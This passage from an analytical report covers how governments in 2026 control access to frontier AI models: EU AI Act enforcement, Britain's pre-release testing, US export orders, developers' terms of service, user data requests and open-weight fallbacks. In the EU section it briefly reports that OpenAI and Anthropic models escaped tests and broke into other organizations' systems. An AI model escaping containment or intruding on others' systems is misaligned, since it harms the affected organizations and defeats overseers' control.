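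Developers and officials also clash over data. In September the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by InternetUA. If they did, they put a commercial or technical advantage ahead of the state's wish to keep Chinese data in China. The report does not establish that they did, but an investigation would itself suggest that the companies and the regulator do not act as one.

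Companies can also bargain over rules before officials adopt them. Lawyers quoted in the state-media account said the October proposal had changed since an earlier draft and reflected several of the companies' requests. State media have an interest in making officials look responsive, but the exemptions for open releases and online services match what developers selling abroad would want.

Companies have less room to disagree once Chinese officials have made a formal decision. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and won in one. Meta had no comparable appeal when China ordered it to give up Manus, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. Meta had to comply even though it said in April that the purchase had fully complied with the law.

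## Countries that depend on foreign AI developers

China could make Meta give up Manus partly because officials had reportedly barred two of the startup's founders from leaving the country. Most governments have no comparable leverage over a leading developer. Their main legal power is over their own markets, where they can block a model or set conditions for selling it. They cannot force a foreign company to supply a model, or force that company's government to allow the sale.

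A government can still use its power over a market to get access, because a company that earns money there has a reason to keep regulators content. But threatening to ban a model carries little weight when the developer isn't selling it there anyway. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 only to vetted American organizations, so a European ban on the model would have had no effect.

### The European Union's powers over models

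The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It does so through its AI Office, which usually begins by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the office demand documents showing that a developer complies with the act, and that the developer can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

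The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May, Anthropic reported annualized sales of $47 billion. The maximum fine for a company with yearly sales of that size would be about $1.4 billion.

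So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq dates them to August 29. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

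In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models escaped tests and broke into other organizations' systems. It received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company or restricted a model.

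Such a case would test how far the act reaches. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers say it covers only models on the market, not models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission also asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU, which suggests that it was still looking for evidence of such an effect.

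The Commission can also argue that a careless internal test could itself violate Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks arising from development. This argument depends less on where the damage occurred. The companies' best reply is the act's exemption for research.

The AI Office also has limited means. It began enforcement with 36 people, and the Commission is still building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself. Enforcement could provoke American retaliation, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against US companies.

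### Europe's wait for Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, but no EU institution was among them. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, warned that this could leave Europe exposed to a new generation of cyberattacks. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

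Foreign governments' access to Mythos depended on the US government as well as Anthropic. The US government at first opposed sharing the model with them, according to CNBC sources cited in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. The two sides then had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while the agency used the model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. A security agency has good reason to worry about such access, since its prompts could reveal weaknesses in European networks to a foreign company.

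The June export order complicated these talks. ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 by September 10, but the Commission said it would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then the agency also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it received within about a week of release. OpenAI had given the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. The contrast suggests that access depends on the developer's choices as well as Washington's.

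The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents ENISA's access to the models as an early result of the AI Act. The act's obligations for the riskiest models had become enforceable five weeks earlier, and the Commission had said it would seek access if necessary, which gives this reading some support. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access, and the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the act.

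The Commission would also have had trouble using Article 92 of the EU AI Act to demand access to Mythos. If the act covers only models on the EU market, Anthropic could argue that it doesn't apply to Mythos, which the company had never generally released. Supplying even a few European partners might bring the model under the act, which would give a cautious developer a reason not to supply any.

### Britain's testing by agreement

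Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, gets unreleased models from developers under voluntary agreements and offers its expertise in return. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the institute found that Mythos Preview completed more than 70 percent of expert-level cybersecurity tasks. At the time, the institute was the only known body outside the United States with access to that model.

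In September, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it withheld Mythos 5.1, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them.

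LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's refusal to that request. This is plausible but unproven. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out, so the request either came later or did not yet apply to OpenAI.

The White House then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the administration. On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

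Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If a developer withdrew its consent, the institute could still test that company's public products through an ordinary account, but it would lose early warning of new capabilities and access to versions with reduced safeguards. It could not test a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 at all.

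Losing Washington's consent would be worse, because Britain could lose early access to every leading American model at once. The institute could ask its American counterpart, CAISI, for test results, but CAISI would decide what to share. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale would let officials keep an untested model out of Britain, but the developer could still sell it elsewhere.

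British officials had worried about losing access to frontier models before Anthropic's refusal. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Without access, Britain would be unable to test the models and would have to look for vulnerabilities with weaker tools. Two government pilot projects used frontier models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

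### How allies responded to the June shutdown

The June order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) noted that the order covered citizens of Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy despite their countries' intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic απενεργοποιεί κορυφαία AI μοντέλα μετά από εντολή των ΗΠΑ* (2026), the European Commission said it was assessing the effects on European users but announced no countermeasures. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners.

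In practice the shutdown affected everyone alike, so allies had a stronger complaint about how access was restored than about the shutdown itself. American institutions got Mythos 5 back first, and foreign institutions' access remained unsettled for months.

The order probably did limited immediate harm to European companies. It covered two models that had been out for three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on them. Customers could go back to an older Claude model or buy from OpenAI or Google. The same order against a model in use for a year would do more damage. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warned that a cutoff during a diplomatic conflict could hurt the whole economy if companies' processes no longer worked without strong AI.

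Intelligence agencies depend on continued service and also handle secrets, which gave them a further reason to look for other suppliers. The News International reports that French and German agencies now work with European companies, but it gives few details.

### The alternatives

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers agreed the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how Europe should respond. Some wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable 5 and should secure access to American models instead.

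| Option | Main cost | Capability | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home developer | Research staff, data and very large training runs | Behind the American leaders so far | Imported chips and continued investment |
| Open-weight model | Hardware and staff to run it | Close to the frontier in the best case | Foreign developers' future releases |
| Domestic computing center | Buildings, chips and electricity | None without a model to run | Imported chips, and often imported models |
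| Negotiated supply | Investment or trade concessions | The best available while the deal lasts | The developer and its government |

#### Home developers

The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large models. Geiping said it had "fallen far behind" over the past two years. Its smaller funding explains part of the gap. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a large sum for a European startup but a small fraction of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing.

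A weaker model can still be useful to a ministry for summarizing documents or translating letters, and the ministry may value a supplier that Washington cannot order to cut off service. A weaker model may not be enough for finding software flaws, because attackers may have a better one. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European developers, since a single home supplier could also fail or change its terms.

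#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models offer a country the quickest protection against a sudden cutoff, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows that they can also be capable.

Running such a model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, which take up over 1,000 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The weights alone would fill at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A government or a large bank can afford that, but a small firm would probably rent space on someone else's machines.

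The larger problem is access to future models. Hein warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing weights, and China's proposed export licenses would give Beijing a way to stop Chinese companies from doing so. A country that relied on Chinese models would keep the ones it had downloaded, but it could fall behind as other countries adopted newer ones. It would also have to check foreign models for hidden behavior.

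#### Domestic computing centers

A computing center lets a country run whatever models it can get. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The fund is a small fraction of what OpenAI has committed to pay through 2030. Geiping also pointed to a shortage of electricity, saying that power generation in Germany had fallen back to its 1985 level.

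A country's access to AI can depend more on who operates a data center than on where it is. If an American company runs Claude on servers in Frankfurt, the US Commerce Department can order the company to stop. A European operator running an open model on its own chips is much harder to cut off, although it would still need imported chips to expand.

#### Guarantees of supply

Röttger proposes tying access to investment in data centers and backing this with credible trade threats. This is probably the cheapest way to get the best models, but a contract with the developer is not enough. Anthropic could promise a European customer ten years of service and still have to switch the model off if the US government ordered it to. A useful guarantee would also need the US government's agreement, for example to give notice before a cutoff or to leave existing versions running.

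Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding those machines would also reduce the supply of chips that Europe needs, so the threat may not be credible in a dispute over one model. Britain's experience in September and October suggests that friendly relations can restore access quickly, but that the US government can change its mind within weeks.

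These options work better together. A government could keep an open model running on domestic hardware for essential services and negotiate for frontier models where the difference in ability matters most, as in cyber defense. This would cost far less than trying to match the American developers. A cutoff would then make service worse but not stop it completely.

### American exports and restrictions on foreign users

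The Trump administration wants other countries to depend on American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of chips, models, security measures and applications. In December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers, with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain. In February 2026 the administration announced the National Champions Initiative, which aims to include partner countries' leading AI companies in the American packages.

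The June order weakened Washington's sales pitch to foreign buyers. Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* reports that a State Department representative, asked whether the restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". The two aims are compatible, since a country can sell a product widely and still withhold its most dangerous version. But buyers also need to know when Washington will withhold it, and the June order came without warning or a published explanation.

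Some parts of a package carry more risk for the buyer than others. Installed chips will normally keep working after a change of policy, but a model that the developer hosts can stop working the same day. Including a national champion could reduce this risk if the local company supplied its own model, which could keep running if the American one went offline. If the local company only built applications on Claude or GPT, its products would stop working too.

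## What public users can rely on

A customer of a hosted model has a contract with the developer but not with the government that can order the model offline. Developers have written these contracts so that the customer bears most of the loss when a government does so.

### What the developers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company must give a business 30 days' notice before ending the contract for its own reasons. If it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, it may end the contract immediately or suspend any part of the service. When it suspends service, it need only make "reasonable efforts" to notify the customer and restore access, and it accepts no liability for resulting losses.

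Individuals can rely on less. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allows the company to discontinue services without notice, although the company says it will try to give some. It may also comply with government "requests or requirements" about providing the service. Because the terms cover requests as well as requirements, Anthropic could withdraw a model from consumers after a phone call from an official without breaking this contract.

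Anthropic promises a partial refund to subscribers who bought on its website if it ends their subscription for "any other reason". The preceding sentences cover users who break the rules and cases where the law requires Anthropic to cut off access, so "other" most naturally excludes both. A subscriber who loses access because of a government order therefore has a weak contractual claim to a refund.

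OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are somewhat better for consumers. If OpenAI discontinues its services, it will give advance notice and refund any prepaid, unused services. It may still suspend an account when the law requires it, and it does not say whether it would then give a refund.

OpenAI's business customers have a firmer promise of continuity. Their current agreement, which took effect on January 1, 2026, commits OpenAI to "deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. A government order could weaken such a promise, as the May 2025 version shows. Under that version, OpenAI could suspend service if the law required, and neither side was liable for failures caused by "governmental action". That protection did not cover payments, so a customer with a minimum spending commitment might have had to keep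 paying.

| Customer | If the company chooses to stop | If the law prohibits service | Refund | Limit on damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Tries to give notice | May stop without notice | Partial, if Anthropic ends a website subscription for its own reasons | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| Anthropic, business | 30 days' notice | May stop immediately | None promised for a suspension | 12 months' fees, but nothing for a suspension |
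| OpenAI, consumer | Advance notice | May suspend the account | Unused prepaid services, if OpenAI discontinues them | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Must deliver for the agreed term | May suspend service | Generally none | 12 months' payments, with some exceptions |

In its May 2024 general terms, Google promises reasonable advance notice when it stops offering a service, with an exception for urgent legal requirements. The terms cover Google's services broadly and do not guarantee that a particular Gemini model will stay available.

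The other contracts have the same gap. A developer that withdraws its newest model but leaves older ones running can argue that it is still providing the service. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement partly addressed this by letting a customer leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do, but the customer had only five business days to decide. Leaving could be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment came due immediately unless the customer had ended the contract for cause.

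### Three customers and one shutdown

Suppose a developer uses Anthropic's terms. One Friday evening the Commerce Department orders it to bar foreign nationals from its newest model, and the developer switches the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. On Monday the Department of Defense separately excludes the developer from defense contracts. After 18 days Commerce lets American users return but keeps the restriction on foreign nationals.

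#### A US consumer

A freelance translator in Ohio who pays $20 a month for a subscription loses the newest model for 18 days but can still use older ones. Her subscription continues, so the refund clause probably does not apply. Even if the developer ended it with 12 days of a 30-day month left, a partial refund would be only $8.

She can cancel, but under Anthropic's consumer terms she would not get a refund for the current month. Disputes must also go to courts in San Francisco, so a claim for a few dollars would not be worth pursuing. An OpenAI customer would normally have to use arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit, unless she opted out within 30 days of opening the account. She could also go to small claims court.

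She can best prepare by saving important conversations and instructions outside the app and keeping a free account with another developer. These steps would also help if a priority order for government work left too little computing capacity for the public.

#### A US defense subcontractor

A small company uses the model to write test software for a radar manufacturer. The Friday order interrupts its work, but the Monday exclusion does more harm because it remains in force after the model is available again. The company can then use the model for commercial customers but must finish the radar software without it.

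The subcontractor has no useful claim against the developer, which is willing to provide the service. It would normally have to seek extra time or money from the radar manufacturer, because it has no contract with the government. The manufacturer might recover some of the cost from the Pentagon if the exclusion changed the terms of an existing contract. If the subcontract already prohibited the developer's products, the subcontractor would probably have to absorb the cost.

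Before signing, the company could ask for a clause that adjusts the price and deadline if the government bans a tool. It should keep defense and commercial code separate and record which parts the model helped write. Otherwise it may have to inspect everything to show that it has complied.

#### A Canadian hospital

A hospital in Toronto pays $5,000 a month for a program that uses the model to summarize patients' records. After 18 days, its access has still not returned, and nobody can tell the hospital when it will. Doctors have to read the full records, and the hospital hires temporary staff to help.

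In this example, the hospital's contract is with the American company, Anthropic, PBC. California law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in San Francisco. Damages would ordinarily be limited to a year's fees, $60,000, but under the suspension clause the hospital could not recover even that. The contract also excludes the cost of substitute services, so the hospital could not recover what it spent on temporary staff. The hospital could complain to the Canadian government, which could press the US government for an exemption but could not order the developer to restore service.

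The hospital therefore has the most reason to prepare. It could require every department to maintain a way of working without the model and to practice it for one day each year. It could also keep a second model ready on its own machines. A second American supplier would help if the order covered only one developer, but would help less if the US government later restricted several.

### When the government wants a user's records

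Governments also seek information about particular users from developers, which is separate from controlling the model. A detective with a warrant for a suspect's conversations can obtain them, but the warrant gives no right to use the model or delay its release. Government testers don't need any customer's prompts to examine an unreleased model.

According to its policy on user data requests, OpenAI (2026) requires US authorities to produce a subpoena, court order or similar document for account details such as a name or email address, and a search warrant or equivalent for the user's prompts and the model's replies. The company notifies the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids this or an exceptional circumstance, such as an emergency, justifies not doing so. It may disclose data without legal process if it believes someone faces death or serious injury.

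Authorities can also ask a company to preserve a user's data while they seek a warrant. OpenAI keeps the data for up to 90 days and will extend this once for another 90. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains that such a request covers only data the company already has, so it does not let officials collect future conversations.

National security demands follow different rules. The FBI can use a national security letter, which does not need a judge's approval, to obtain limited information about a user's identity. The government can also seek content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Companies may publish the number of such demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024.

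Ordinary requests are easier to count. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026. As of September, Anthropic had published none for any period after the second half of 2025.

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
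| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose more than elevenfold in a year and a half. The number of users also changed, so the rise doesn't show that officials became more intrusive toward each user. The totals are still very small for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

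Developers do not disclose data in response to every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 83 percent of content requests and 65 percent of requests for account data, but in only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data in both content requests it received and in 7 of the 20 requests for account data. Google says it tries to narrow overly broad requests and sometimes refuses them. Its totals are harder to use here because they cover users of all its services, not just Gemini.

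Controls on a model can indirectly increase the records available to investigators. Anthropic decided to keep all data sent to Mythos and Fable for 30 days to detect attacks, according to Lawfare. A rule that made developers check nationality would have a similar effect, because they would have to collect proof of citizenship or immigration status. Investigators could then use a warrant or subpoena to get information that the companies did not previously hold.

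### How users reacted in February

Users can switch products, which is the one remedy that doesn't require a lawyer. On February 27, the government moved against Anthropic, while OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. The next day, Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. Harris and Cho think the government's actions contributed to this and cite reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT in protest.

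The first-place ranking shows that Claude attracted more new interest than other apps that day. It doesn't show how many people downloaded Claude, kept using it or paid for it, and it leaves out Android phones and business customers. Some people probably wanted to support Anthropic's position, while others may have tried an app they had just seen in the news.

ChatGPT uninstalls are also hard to interpret, because a person can delete the app and keep using the website, and deleting the app does not by itself cancel a subscription. So reports of a backlash do not show that OpenAI lost many customers for good. The episode does show that punishing a developer can bring it customers, which may make punishment less effective against a company that sells mainly to the public.

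Opinion polls cover government rules for AI better than they cover the dispute. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of US adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. A Gallup survey that year found that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither shows that the public wants officials to choose who gets a new model, since a person can support safety tests and still oppose secret customer lists.

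### Is there a right to use a model?

Some critics treat restrictions on AI as restrictions on speech. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Combs that a few people could soon control an "extraordinarily powerful expressive technology". If AI is an expressive technology, users might argue that the First Amendment protects their access to it, because the amendment covers listeners as well as speakers.

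The Supreme Court said in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the Constitution protects the right to receive information and ideas. It had earlier struck down a law, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), under which the post office held certain communist publications from abroad until the addressee asked for them in writing. A user could argue that an order against a model similarly blocks a source of information.

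But these cases concerned material that people had written or filmed. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech, and its usefulness to the reader may not be enough to protect it. A judge could also see an order against a model capable of dangerous hacking as a rule about what the product can do, rather than about the ideas it expresses.

The closest recent precedent favors the government. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app, and much of its content was plainly speech. The Court accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data as a justification unrelated to that content. But Congress had passed a specific law in that case, while the June order against Anthropic rested on export rules that were poorly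 suited to remote use.

Informal requests are even harder for users to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case by social media users and two states because they had not shown that pressure from officials was likely to cause future restrictions. If OpenAI limited a new model after a White House request, a user would have to distinguish the government's influence from OpenAI's own caution, because the First Amendment does not stop a private company from withdrawing its product.

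The claim would be much stronger if officials ordered a model to stop answering questions about an opposition party. That order would target ideas directly, and an American user could identify the information the government had blocked. The Canadian hospital could not use this argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

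### Keeping an open-weight model in reserve

A downloaded model protects users more reliably than a lawsuit because the developer cannot switch it off. Its quality as a replacement depends on which model the user can run. Nolan wrote in August that open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI repeatedly came "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark, which suggests that the best open models trail by months rather than years on some tasks. That result does not establish the size of the overall gap.

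An ordinary user cannot run a model as large as Kimi K3 at home. A laptop can hold a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes about 4 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, but a model that small is much weaker. It could help the translator draft an email, though she should expect more mistakes in difficult work.

Users can rent access to a large open model, and several companies may host the same one. If one host closes a customer's account, the customer can move to another and keep using the same model. This protects users less than owning the hardware would, because a government can still order the hosts within its reach to stop offering the model.

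A local model also keeps patients' records on the hospital's own machines, so a US agency could not get them from an American AI company. But the hospital would have to keep the system secure, install updates and check the summaries for errors. The defense subcontractor would also have to confirm that its contract permits the model, especially if the model is Chinese.

Users have to test a fallback on real work to know whether it is good enough. The hospital could have its usual model and the open one summarize the same 100 anonymized records, then ask doctors to grade the summaries. If the doctors accepted 95 from the usual model and 85 from the open one, the hospital could plan for staff to redo ten more summaries in every hundred during a shutdown. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

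### What users gain from government involvement

Government testing can protect people from a model's mistakes and misuse, including people who never use it, because outside testers can find weaknesses that a developer rushing to release a product has missed. But users can see when a model is unavailable, not how many attacks a delay prevented.

How much a restriction hurts users depends heavily on its timing. GPT-5.6's 13-day preview delayed public access to a model people did not yet have, while the June shutdown removed models customers were already using. Users therefore have good reason to prefer a short review before release to a sudden withdrawal afterward. Some dangers will appear only after release, so officials would still need the power to act then.

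Legislators could also give users rights that the developers' contracts leave out. They could require refunds when a government order makes a paid service unavailable, and notice before a shutdown unless waiting would be dangerous. They could let existing customers keep using an older version while officials examine the new one. Mandatory law on refunds already overrides the developers' terms, so a statute could improve the translator's position without her having to negotiate.
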